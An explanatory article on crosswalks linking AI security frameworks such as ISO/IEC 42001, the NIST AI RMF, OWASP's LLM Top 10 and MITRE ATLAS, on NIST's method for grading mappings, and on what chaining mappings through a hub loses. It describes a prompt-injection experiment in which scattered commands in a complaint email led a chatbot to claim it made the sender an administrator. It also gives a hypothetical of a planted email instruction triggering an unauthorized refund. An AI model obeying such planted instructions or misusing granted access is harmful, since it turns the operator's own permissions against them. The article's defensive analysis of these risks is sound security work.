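# Crosswalks between AI security frameworks: what they cover and which threats they miss

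## What the main AI security frameworks contain and what a crosswalk states

A crosswalk is a table that links items in one framework to related items in another. Security and compliance teams use crosswalks so that work done for one framework can count towards another. Each link is called a mapping, though many people also use that word for the whole table. The AI security frameworks that crosswalks link come from international standards bodies, a US government agency, non-profit groups and an industry alliance, which wrote them for different readers and purposes.

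Suppose a company sells a customer-service assistant built on a large language model (LLM) and holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. A prospective customer sends a security questionnaire based on a list of risks published by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The customer asks how the company handles prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The customer also asks about excessive agency, which Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains as giving an AI system too much power to act on its own. The company has no document arranged by OWASP's risks, but it has a crosswalk, which it sends with the certificate.

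Tables of this sort are easy to find. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including publications of ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That makes 1,275 pairs, far more than a customer's security team would work through by hand. OWASP offers the table to help users find controls for a given risk and assess gaps in coverage. Whether the company's reply answers the customer depends on what kinds of items each row links.

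### What each framework lists

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets out requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023, and that edition was still current in mid-2026, when *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared it with other frameworks. The main requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, or a requirement to have such a measure. Organizations can obtain a certificate, which accredited bodies typically issue for three years with annual audits in between. The certificate covers the organization's processes and does not attest that a particular product is safe. The standard does not define which risks are too high, so that is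 left to the organization, its contracts or the law. A certified company chooses which Annex A controls it needs and records its reasons in a statement of applicability, so two certificate holders may run different sets of controls.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance, and organizations cannot be certified against it. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which NIST divides into categories and subcategories. Subcategories describe outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them. For example, an organization meets Measure 2.7 when it has evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system.

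Version 1.0 of the AI RMF dates from 26 January 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries a notice that the text is under revision. Part of the reason, according to the online copy of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), is that the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised text was out by October 2026, so version 1.0 remains the one to map to. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and several other associations wrote to the Commerce Department in February to ask that its "targeted modifications" preserve the core structure and functions. If the functions and the numbering of the subcategories stay the same, most existing crosswalk rows will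 remain valid, and maintainers will need to recheck only the rows that rely on deleted wording. A row that links OWASP's entry on misinformation to the AI RMF would be one of the first to recheck.

A recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Searches of recent NIST documents for material to map should therefore include both terms.

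NIST publishes profiles that apply the AI RMF to a particular technology or sector. For language models, crosswalks most often cite the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the AI RMF's four functions. A mapping to AI 600-1 can therefore refer to a risk or an action, and a crosswalk should specify which. Like the AI RMF, the profile is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, while the AI RMF itself is open for revision.

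OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for ranked lists of software weaknesses. Its GenAI Security Project maintains two relevant lists, and OWASP offers no certification against either. The third version of the Top 10 for LLM Applications appeared in early August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Its top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources and money), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers agents, which are systems in which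 a model calls tools and acts over several steps. According to the project's leads, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream effects.

The value of a claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10" depends partly on how OWASP ranks the entries. OWASP based earlier editions solely on a vote of practitioners. In 2026, Help Net Security reports, the vote carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents carried the other 25%. Prompt injection stayed first even though the databases contain few incidents of it. OWASP attributes the low count to defenders working so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks are recorded. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. Either way, the list is an informed selection, and a company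 that addresses all ten risks may still face others. The numbering also changes between editions. Improper output handling was number five in 2025 and is now number ten, so a crosswalk row that identifies a risk by rank without the year may point to the wrong one.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer networks. MITRE updates ATLAS in numbered releases, so a crosswalk should state which release it is based on. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) points out that ATLAS has no procedure for assessing a system. There is no ATLAS certificate, and without such a procedure it is unclear what one would certify.

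NIST Special Publication 800-53 is much older than any of these and covers information systems in general. It is a catalogue of security and privacy controls in twenty families. Each control has its own identifier, such as AC-2 for Account Management in the access control family. NIST published the current version, Revision 5, in 2020 and amends it through minor releases such as 5.2.0 of August 2025. US federal agencies select controls from the catalogue, assess how well they work in a given system and then authorize that system to operate. NIST issues no certificate for it. For AI, NIST has been preparing overlays, which are sets of additions and changes that adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system, and it scheduled an update on them for a workshop in January 2026.

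The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls written for AI systems from the start. The Alliance also provides mappings from the matrix to other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, have proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Each level is defined by the attackers it should withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable state operations at SL5.

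### Why unlike items are hard to link

The kind of entry differs among these documents. The table gives one example of each kind and the condition an organization must meet to fairly count as having dealt with it.

| Kind of item | Where it appears | Example | An organization has dealt with it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management requirement | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Assess the risks of AI systems (Clause 6.1) | an auditor finds the process in place and in use |
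| Outcome | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Security and resilience evaluated and documented (Measure 2.7) | it can show the result, whatever the method |
| Vulnerability | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Excessive agency | attackers and errors can no longer do serious harm through it |
| Attacker technique | MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, as a step in an attack | its defences block, detect or contain the step |
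| Technical control | NIST SP 800-53 Rev. 5 | Account Management (AC-2) | an assessor finds the measure working as specified |
| Level of protection | RAND's SL1 to SL5 | SL3 | attackers of the stated capability fail |

The kinds overlap slightly. SP 800-53 contains procedural as well as technical controls, AI 600-1 includes both risks and actions, and ATLAS lists mitigations as well as techniques. Still, the right-hand column shows why a crosswalk between two of these documents differs from one between two control lists.

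Mapping one control list to another is the easy case because both describe things an organization does, so a reader can compare the texts and ask whether a company that does one has thereby done the other. Even then, a link alone does not show how two controls are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, give the example of a standard whose identity governance control is mapped to AC-2. The two controls could be equivalent, one could be a part or a precondition of the other, or they could merely overlap. The user has to go back to both documents to find out, so Scarfone and colleagues judge that such mappings save people only a little time.

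A row that maps a vulnerability to a control makes a different kind of claim, that the control reduces the vulnerability. Comparing their wording can't show whether it does, or by how much. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured such an effect in an experiment. They set up a sandboxed chatbot, running on Llama-3-8b, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times, counting an attack as successful if the model strayed from its task, disclosed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. 80% of the attacks succeeded. In one, the attacker had scattered pieces of a command through an ordinary-looking complaint about an order, and the model put them together and replied that it had made the sender an administrator. The success rate fell to 15% after they stripped markup from incoming documents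 and enclosed each email in tags so that the model would treat it as text to read and not as instructions.

A crosswalk would record that result as one row mapping prompt injection to a control on input handling. The row would be the same if the success rate had fallen to zero, or to 60%. The figures call for some caution because they come from one small model in one sandbox and appear to be rounded (15% of 150 attempts is not a whole number). A different model or a more patient attacker would very likely produce different figures, and a general-purpose table has no place to record how they depend on either.

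The certified company's link is harder to defend. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess the risks of its AI systems, and a competent assessment of a customer-service assistant would consider prompt injection, so a mapper can truthfully link Clause 6.1 to prompt injection. By the same reasoning, the mapper could link the clause to all 51 vulnerabilities in OWASP's crosswalk, because any of them might turn up in a risk assessment. Yet the company can satisfy the clause with a sound assessment that ends in a decision to accept the risk. The customer needs to know what the company concluded about prompt injection, which controls it chose, and how those controls performed in testing. The crosswalk can help the customer ask for the right records, but it can't replace them.

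Protection levels are also hard to map, because a level specifies how capable an attacker the controls are meant to stop. Any serious scheme for guarding model weights includes account management at both lower and higher levels. A crosswalk row from AC-2 (account management) to SL4 would therefore match the topic correctly, but it wouldn't show whether a company's account management could hold off a well-funded state agency.

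Loose wording makes this easier to overlook. OWASP's crosswalk is described as linking vulnerabilities to "controls in 25 frameworks", one of which is ATLAS. But ATLAS consists mostly of attacks, with some mitigations. A link from a vulnerability to an attack technique can show a tester how an intruder would exploit the weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone has put a defence in place. Scarfone and colleagues observe that "mapping" and "crosswalk" have no consistent definition, and that people who make these tables often don't state the tables' purpose or assumptions, so users have to guess both.

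### Why organizations want crosswalks, and what divides opinion about them

Companies want crosswalks because handling each framework separately duplicates work. In Dhiman's account, a company's security and compliance staff adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard they already know. Its engineers and risk managers adopt the NIST framework, and its lawyers read the EU AI Act on their own. The company ends up with several inventories of the same AI systems, several risk registers and several sets of monitoring reports, and it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for what. With a good crosswalk, the company could use one library of controls and one body of evidence for every audit. For example, it could use a single up-to-date inventory of AI systems for both a certification audit and a customer's questionnaire.

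Scarfone and colleagues list the questions, besides cost, that organizations bring to crosswalk tables. Organizations ask how conforming to one standard helps with another, and which parts of the second the first doesn't address. They also ask which requirements a single assessment would validate across everything they have to comply with, and what changed between two versions of a guideline. The last question has become more important as OWASP reorders its list and NIST rewrites its framework.

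The law can also give companies a reason to show that they follow a framework. Colorado's original AI statute recognized following either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court. The state repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, so a company that had mapped its controls to the old provisions would have had to check every mapping again.

These benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence of how large they are. Dhiman relies largely on analyses by practitioners and does not quantify the saving, and the unified scheme he proposes has not yet been tested in the field. Scarfone and colleagues offer guidance for people who make mappings and did not set out to measure what mappings achieve.

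There are two views of what crosswalks do for security, as opposed to paperwork. The hopeful view relies on modular standards, which cover separate parts of a problem and are meant to be used together. No single body knows enough to write well about management systems, attack techniques and the physical protection of servers, so it makes sense for each to write about what it knows and for crosswalks to connect the results. Scarfone and colleagues hope that mappings made by a common method will eventually link security and privacy concepts from many sources into "a single concept system". In this view, a blank cell is among the most useful things in a crosswalk table because it shows a company where it needs to find another standard or write its own control.

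Dhiman takes the other view, that crosswalks hide gaps. He calls the control-level crosswalks now in common use incomplete and in places misleading. The usual table lists a clause, a function and an article of law side by side, which implies that the frameworks are roughly interchangeable. He names three differences that remain however the frameworks are aligned. First, a binding law, a voluntary guideline and a certifiable standard have different force. Second, the EU's law governs AI systems and the parties responsible for them, NIST's framework governs the work of managing risk, and ISO's standard governs an organization's management system. Third, they treat risk differently. Under the EU's Act, a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance, while NIST's method is to measure risk in context and keep measuring it. He argues that a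 mapping that ignores these differences can fail without anyone noticing. He objects to tables that record only correspondences, and he builds a unified scheme of his own that keeps the differences visible. He argues from the documents and does not report a case in which a company missed a threat because it trusted a crosswalk.

The customer's question about excessive agency shows why the difference between the two views matters. The assistant might have a valid account in the company's order system, with permission to issue refunds, and a planted instruction in an email might lead it to refund an order that nobody placed. This is authorized-access abuse, which is harm done through access that the company validly granted. The approvals are on file, the company has carried out its ISO risk assessment, and a crosswalk may well link excessive agency to every framework the customer cares about.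 The modular standards work together as intended if the crosswalk leads the customer to a control that caps refunds or requires a person to approve them, and to evidence that the control works. If every link ends at a document about accounts and assessments, the refund will still go through even though the crosswalk has no gaps.

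## How to record the relation between two items, and what chaining mappings loses

A crosswalk can lead a customer from excessive agency to a control that caps refunds only if its makers chose their links carefully and recorded what each one means. NIST Internal Report 8477 (Scarfone et al., February 2024) gives a method for doing this. Anyone who submits a mapping to NIST's public catalogue must follow this method, which also works between two documents that NIST didn't write. For example, the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), a large catalogue of controls with mappings to many laws and standards, applies it to ISO/IEC 42001 in *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026).

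### What to write down before comparing items

Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to start by writing down five assumptions:

1. who will use the mapping, and what those people already know;
2. why they would use it;
3. which kinds of item it links, and at what level of detail;
4. whether it runs from A to B, from B to A, or both ways;
5. how exhaustive it is.

The company with the customer-service assistant could state all five in one sentence: "Customers' security reviewers need to know, for each risk in OWASP's 2026 LLM list, which Annex A controls of ISO/IEC 42001 directly reduce it, leaving out weaker links." This wording excludes the link from Clause 6.1 to prompt injection, since the clause is not an Annex A control.

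A mapping's level of detail determines how much work it takes and how useful it is. A mapper can quickly link an item to one of the 20 control families in SP 800-53, but users learn very little from a family name like "access control." Mapping to every individual control and any enhancements it has may take more time than the team has and produce more detail than users want. NIST leaves the choice to the mapper, who should consider what the intended users need.

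The fifth assumption matters most to anyone who uses a crosswalk to find gaps. NIST advises against exhaustive mapping in most cases, because indirect and tenuous links would make the useful ones hard to find, and recommends recording only the strongest direct relationships. That is sensible advice for a table that points people to further reading, but a blank cell may then mean either that the mapper chose not to record a weak relation or that nobody compared the pair. A mapper who wants users to rely on the gaps has to check every pair in the stated scope and write "no relationship" where none is found.

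### From a bare link to a graded one

NIST defines four styles for recording relations. The simplest is the concept crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. NIST recommends it for pointing readers to more information, for linking weakly related kinds of items, and for teams with few resources. Because the table records nothing else about a link, readers can infer what it means only from the written assumptions.

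A supportive relationship mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. The mapper can state that A supports B, that B supports A, or that the two are identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, or contradictory. A "supports" link can also have one of three properties. "Example of" means that A is one way to achieve B but is not necessary for it. "Integral to" means that A is a required component of B. "Precedes" means that A must be in place before B but is not part of it.

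These properties resolve the ambiguity of a bare link between identity governance and AC-2 (Account Management). In a NIST project on zero trust architecture, a design in which no user or device gets access by default, the mappers marked identity governance as integral to AC-2. They marked it as preceding AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), because enforcement depends on access authorizations that identity governance helps supply. A planner can see from the second link that identity governance has to come first and that it won't deliver AC-4 by itself.

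Set theory relationship mapping treats two items, A and B, as sets of content and compares them. There are five possible results: A is a subset of B, A is a superset of B, they are equal, they intersect (each has some content that the other lacks), or they have no relationship. The mapper must also give one of three rationales for the comparison: syntactic (based on the wording), semantic (based on the meaning), or functional (based on what happens when people carry out the two items). NIST recommends this style for documents of the same type, such as two versions of one standard.

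Structural mapping records which items are parents and children of others, usually within one document. For instance, AC-2 is a child of the access control family. This is the most objective style because it copies the document's existing structure, but it doesn't show whether an organization needs the child to achieve the parent.

NIST uses two of its own frameworks to show why the rationale matters. PR.AC-1, an outcome in version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), requires organizations to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials "for authorized devices, users and processes". PR.AC-P1 in the Privacy Framework has the same wording except that it ends with "individuals, processes, and devices". Compared syntactically, the two intersect because each contains a word the other lacks. Compared semantically, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the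 same thing in their respective documents, but PR.AC-1 is a subset of PR.AC-P1 if users are only some of the individuals. NIST's published mapping lists the pair as equal, with a semantic rationale. "Intersects with" would also be correct if the rationale were recorded as syntactic.

Deleting columns turns a graded mapping into a bare one, but restoring the grades requires an expert to compare both documents. Conversion between the graded styles is partly automatic. "Subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)" and "equal" becomes "equivalent", but "intersects with" has no counterpart because it records that two items overlap but not how.

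A mapper can also score how much two items have in common. NIST calls this score relationship strength, but it does not measure how strong an attacker a control can stop. The National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program, which runs NIST's catalogue of mappings, treats the score as optional and subjective. According to Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, NIST prescribes no method for calculating it. The Secure Controls Framework includes the score in its mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, but from Clause 1 to the start of Clause 6.1.2, every "subset of" scores 10, every "intersects with" scores 5 and every "no relationship" scores 0, so the number only repeats the label. The Cloud Security Alliance uses three gap grades instead.

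The method has limits that matter for AI threats. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that people studying a technology's risks cannot use it to map the technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, and they suggest that anyone who needs to do this talk to NIST about a custom style. The method also has no field for evidence that a control works, or for whether a document is binding law or voluntary guidance.

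### Grading one row of the crosswalk that NIST hosts

NIST hosts a crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 that links items without describing how they relate. It has two columns, a title and no introduction, so it states none of the five assumptions beyond the names of the two documents. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page names Microsoft as the provider. NIST requires crosswalks listed there to reflect the AI RMF accurately, but does not require the same for the other document. It also says that a listing does not imply endorsement or comprehensive coverage.

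The table is also older than the standard. INCITS and NIST (2023) presented it at a joint workshop on 28 September 2023 (INCITS is a US committee for information technology standards). ISO published the standard that December, and the table's heading still refers to the final draft. Such tables can be updated. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) replaced an earlier table that also relied on a final draft. The ISO/IEC 42001 table also has errors that could mislead a user. At Govern 3.2 it gives B.3.2 the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to Clause 9.3.2, and at Map 1.4 it calls B.2.2 "Customers" when B.2.2 is about AI policy.

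The company's customer would care about the row for Measure 2.7, on security and resilience. The table links it to seven items in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. An outcome and a piece of guidance are different kinds of item, so the supportive style fits best. The grades below are based only on the titles of the ISO items, because the crosswalk doesn't print their full text. A mapper with the licensed text might change one or two grades.

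| ISO/IEC 42001 item | How it supports Measure 2.7 | What the organization would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| B.2.3 Alignment with other organizational policies | Example of | Apply its security policy to this AI system and test it |
| B.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities | Precedes | Have the responsible person carry out the evaluation |
| B.5.2 AI system impact assessment process | Example of | Find out how easily an attacker could cause the impact |
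| B.6.1.2 Objectives for responsible development of AI system | Precedes | Measure the system against the objectives |
| B.6.2.3 Documentation of AI system design and development | Example of | Document test results as well as the design |
| B.7.2 Data for development and enhancement of AI system | Example of | Evaluate attacks that don't go through training data |
| B.9.3 Objectives for responsible use of AI system | Precedes | Check whether the system in use meets the objectives |

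All seven items support Measure 2.7 in part. None is equivalent to it, and none is clearly integral to it, since a team could test an assistant for prompt injection without any of them. A stricter mapper would change the three "precedes" entries to "example of", because teams sometimes run security tests before anyone has written objectives. Two careful people can therefore grade this row differently, and the reasons in the right-hand column would let them find out why.

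The grading also reveals an omission. The ISO item closest to Measure 2.7 is probably B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, where a reader would expect to find testing. The crosswalk links B.6.2.4 to twelve other subcategories, including Measure 2.6 on safety, but not to Measure 2.7. The Measure 2.7 row also leaves out AI risk assessment. A company could follow all seven links in that row and file a document for each without ever testing its assistant by attacking it. With bare links, a row of seven looks better supported than a row of one, and nobody would notice that the most useful link is missing. NIST's method would probably have exposed the gap, because a mapper who had to explain why each of the seven items gives only partial support would start to wonder which item covers the rest.

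### What remains when mappings are chained

Often the two documents that a company needs to compare, A and C, have not been mapped to each other, but both have been mapped to a third, B. One shortcut is to follow the links from A to B and then from B to C. NIST's OLIR catalogue has a tool that does this automatically. Every entry in the catalogue links a NIST publication, called the focal document, to a reference document. The tool can therefore join two reference documents that share a focal document, and NIST calls the results derived relationship mappings.

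Keller and colleagues give the example of requirement 3.4.1 in SP 800-171, NIST's security requirements for organizations that handle sensitive government information. It links to CM-8, a control in SP 800-53, and CM-8 links to four subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst comparing SP 800-171 with that framework can start with those four instead of reading everything. NIST treats links derived this way as unverified and non-authoritative, only a starting point for the analyst's own comparison.

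The two relations in the chain determine how much a derived link can guarantee. The table applies when both mappers used the same rationale and B is not empty.

| Relation of A to B | B is a subset of C | B is a superset of C | B intersects with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a subset of B | A is a subset of C | No guaranteed overlap | No guaranteed overlap |
| A is a superset of B | Some overlap | A is a superset of C | Some overlap |
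| A intersects with B | Some overlap | No guaranteed overlap | No guaranteed overlap |

Only two of the nine combinations keep a definite relation between A and C. If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Likewise, if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. If A and C both contain B, they share at least B, but either may contain much else. If A and C are both inside B, they may not overlap at all. For example, a rule on passwords and a rule on fire doors could both be subsets of "protect access to systems and buildings", and chaining through that item would link them. Two "intersects with" links don't establish any relation between A and C, since A may overlap with one part of B and C with another.

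Coverage figures have the same problem. Suppose B and C have ten requirements each, A meets six of B's, and six of B's also appear in C. A misses only four of B's requirements, so it must meet at least two of the six that B shares with C, and it may meet all six. A therefore meets between two and six of C's ten requirements through B. If both figures were five instead of six, the range would be zero to five.

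If B has *n* requirements, of which A meets *a* and C shares *c*, the smallest possible overlap is *a* + *c* − *n*, or zero if that is negative. The largest is the smaller of *a* and *c*. If *n* is ten, *a* and *c* are both six, and the matches are random, the average overlap is 3.6 requirements. Real frameworks may overlap more than this, because some requirements, such as keeping an inventory, appear in almost all of them. Unusual requirements are the most likely to be missing from the overlap, and a new threat will often need one.

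C's other four requirements have no counterpart in B, so the chain doesn't show which, if any, of them A meets. Longer chains lose more information. If each framework has ten requirements and shares eight with the next, the guaranteed overlap with A falls by two at every link and reaches zero at the fifth. A mapper can avoid most of this loss by recording which requirements match, not only how many. With two lists of named requirements, anyone can count the overlap within B instead of relying on the range.

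NIST does not accept that two "equal" links in a row establish a third, although they would in set logic. Keller and colleagues warn that a derived "equal" does not make two items identical, and that implementing one does not amount to complying with the other. PR.AC-1 and PR.AC-P1 show why this caution is reasonable. One mapper may have compared wording and another meaning, for different users and purposes, but chaining their labels assumes they made the same kind of comparison. Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about chains of "supports" links.

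A real chain from ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI RMF shows the problem on a small scale. The Secure Controls Framework marks Clause 4.1, on understanding the organization and its context, as a subset of its control AAT-01, which requires policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing the risks of AI and autonomous technologies. AAT-01 nearly repeats Govern 1 of the AI RMF, as quoted in INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), except that Govern 1 mentions only AI. Read strictly, AAT-01 is therefore a superset of Govern 1. The chain then doesn't guarantee any overlap between Clause 4.1 and Govern 1, even though AAT-01 and Govern 1 are almost the same, because the labels don't record how small the difference is.

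The chain finds a true relation between Clause 4.1 and Govern 1 but gets its type wrong. A sensible analyst would treat AAT-01 and Govern 1 as equal and conclude that Clause 4.1 is a subset of Govern 1. However, in a note in the SCF's table, the mapper objects that Clause 4.1 brings in climate change, which the mapper considers irrelevant to cybersecurity. Neither AAT-01 nor Govern 1 mentions climate change, so part of the clause arguably lies outside both, and "intersects with" would be the safer label. The crosswalk on NIST's site supports the relation itself, since it also links Clause 4.1 to Govern 1.1. The type is wrong because the first label was slightly too strong and the second step carried the error forward.

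### The hub catalogue

Despite these losses, people choose to chain mappings because mapping every framework to every other takes too much work. Eight frameworks form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), but using one as a hub and linking the other seven to it takes only seven mappings. A hub also reduces maintenance work. When one of the outer frameworks changes, the team rechecks one mapping instead of seven, though a change to the hub affects all seven mappings.

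The number of mappings a hub saves grows quickly with the number of frameworks. According to *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026), the SCF maps more than 200 laws and frameworks to more than 1,500 controls. Two hundred documents form 19,900 pairs, but linking each document to one separate hub takes only 200 mappings. Nobody is going to write 19,900 mappings, so most pairs will realistically have either a chain through a hub or no mapping.

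Mapping through a hub loses whatever the hub cannot express. Farinha measured this loss for AppSec Core, a model of secure software engineering that he built and to which he mapped many outside documents. He doesn't offer it as a crosswalk between them, but it is structured like a hub. The model has 259 elements in ten domains. Twenty technical sources, including SP 800-53, contained 3,247 rows other than headings and context. Of these, 2,458 (75.7%) matched an element of the model, and 789 fell outside its boundary. The unmatched rows included 327 of the 1,196 controls in SP 800-53, mostly those on organizational matters, staff and the physical environment.

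Farinha deliberately excluded this content because he wanted a model of what engineers do, and he recorded the reason for each exclusion. Using the model as a hub would still give misleading results. Suppose SP 800-53 and a scheme for protecting model weights both require locked server rooms. Anyone who read the two side by side would match these requirements at once. But neither requirement has a place in the model, so a chain through it would show no link between them, and the user would mistake the hub's omission for a gap in the frameworks.

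Material on AI fitted Farinha's model less easily. He compared the model with five AI sources, including ATLAS, OWASP's 2025 LLM list and the AI RMF, using software that scores text similarity. Of the sources' 404 items, 267 (66.1%) had at least one link above the similarity threshold, short of the 70% he had set in advance. Several language models and then Farinha himself reviewed the other 137, and he concluded that the model's existing elements could accommodate them. That may be right, but Farinha both designed the model and made the final decision.

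Chaining mappings through a hub can lose even the content that the hub expresses. In the Secure Controls Framework, 18 of the 19 links for Clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, on leadership, are "intersects with", as are 10 of the 11 for Clause 4.1. Another framework linked to the same controls may or may not overlap with the ISO clause. Following a path through these links gives a list of passages worth comparing, and a compliance team that reports the path as coverage claims more than the labels support. OpenCRE, OWASP's hub for application security, gives users less information, since Farinha found that its links do not record strength. OpenCRE's analysis tool ranks the paths between two standards by a computed score.

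A hub can also make one omission look like a consensus. If a hub has a control for approving accounts but none for limiting what an approved account can do in a single transaction, OWASP's entry on excessive agency and a payment standard's rule on transaction limits would both link to account approval or to nothing. A company checking the refund problem would see the same answer for every framework in the catalogue and might reasonably take it as confirmation. Mapping eight frameworks directly to each other gives people 28 chances to notice that the two texts belong together, while the hub's designers have only one, when they decide what the hub contains.

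### How far mappers agree, and how accurate software is

All these calculations depend on the individual links being correct. No study appears to have measured how often experts agree when they separately map one security framework to another. Keller and colleagues say that differences of opinion lead to inconsistent associations, but give no figures. This gap is surprising, given how many compliance decisions rely on such tables.

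The closest evidence comes from a related task. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) examined whether the written policies of two organizations covered 1,007 controls from SP 800-53 fully, partly or not at all, using experts' assessments as the reference. Links between frameworks may well be harder to judge, because companies write their policies to meet requirements of that kind, while OWASP did not write its vulnerability descriptions to answer ISO's clauses.

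Saha and Shukla built an automated tool, PACE, which retrieves relevant policy passages and then judges whether they are sufficient. Against the experts' grades, it reached F1 scores of 88.54% and 82.31%. (F1 combines the share of a tool's findings that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds.) Accuracy improved when the tool had a separate step for deciding whether coverage was complete or partial. A policy may require access reviews without naming who does them or how often, and a tool that only looks for matching topics would count that as covered. Mappings between frameworks have the same weakness when a mapper, human or automated, links two items because they mention the same subject.

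There is less evidence on links between two catalogues. *AspisAI* (2026) presents a single-author compliance framework with its own mappings between the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and ISO controls. The author checked seven of these mappings against NIST's official references, and four matched exactly. The other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family. The paper does not count these as genuine errors, but an auditor might, since neighbouring controls can require quite different things. Seven cases are also too few to support a general error rate.

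*Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested automated mapping between CAPEC and ATT&CK, two MITRE catalogues of attacks. A language model that chose among retrieved candidates made fewer false links than a method that took the most similar text. The paper proposes involving experts in validation as future work, to make the mappings more reliable and easier to interpret. Language models have improved much since 2024, so the comparison shows little about what current ones can do.

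Farinha provides the most useful evidence on how to test a mapping, partly because he corrects his own earlier claims. He had compared his text-similarity links with two outside sets of references and reported agreement of 100% for 35 items and 97.46% for 355. When he shuffled the pairs at random, the same measure gave 98.2% and 97.3%. It counted a match whenever any link of one item shared a broad domain with any link of the other, and each item had links to about half of the ten domains, so almost any pair would have passed. Under a stricter measure, which required the same top match on both sides, agreement fell to 19.7% and 10.0%.

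Farinha spot-checked 30 links of each kind and judged 63% of the similarity links wrong, compared with 17% of the mappings he had reviewed by hand. He also tested his mappings on 138 pairs of items that a NIST framework for secure software development cross-references. His mappings placed both items under the same main objective in 42.8% of pairs, compared with 8.7% of shuffled pairs, and under at least one shared objective in 70.3%, compared with 21.2%. But Farinha made the mappings, judged the spot check himself, and had used an earlier run of the cross-reference test to correct some links. Nobody has yet measured whether a second expert would agree with him.

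His two tests show that a buyer should ask anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for a crosswalk how they define a match and what shuffled links would score under the same definition. Agreement of 97% is impressive only if random links score much lower, say 20%. A second mapper can provide the missing check on human judgement by grading a sample without seeing the first mapper's answers. Scarfone and colleagues already recommend that other experts review a sample before the main work starts, so grading it blind and publishing the agreement rate would add little work.

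## How to read the AI Controls Matrix and its gap figures

The Cloud Security Alliance has graded every control in its AI Controls Matrix against five outside frameworks and published the totals. Using the totals for ISO/IEC 42001, one person could report that the standard covers 59% of the matrix and another that it covers 98%, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. A coverage figure depends on which document supplied the list of items, which items stayed on the list, and what counted as a match.

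### What version 1.1 contains

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the first version had in 2025. The catalogue includes everything in the Cloud Security Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, which covers cloud services in general. Bregkou works for the Alliance, so her explanations of the gaps come from the matrix's publisher.

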